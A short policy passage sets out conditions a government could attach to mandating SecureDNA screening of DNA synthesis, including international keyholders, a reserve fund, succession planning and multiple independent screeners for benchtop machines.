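Before approving SecureDNA for mandatory screening, a government could require keyholders in different countries, published accounts, a reserve fund and a tested plan for another body to take over. It could also require benchtop machines to accept permission from any one of at least two independent screeners, so that laboratories could keep working if one failed. Each additional screener would need the same scrutiny as the first, since the machines would be only as secure as the weakest screener.
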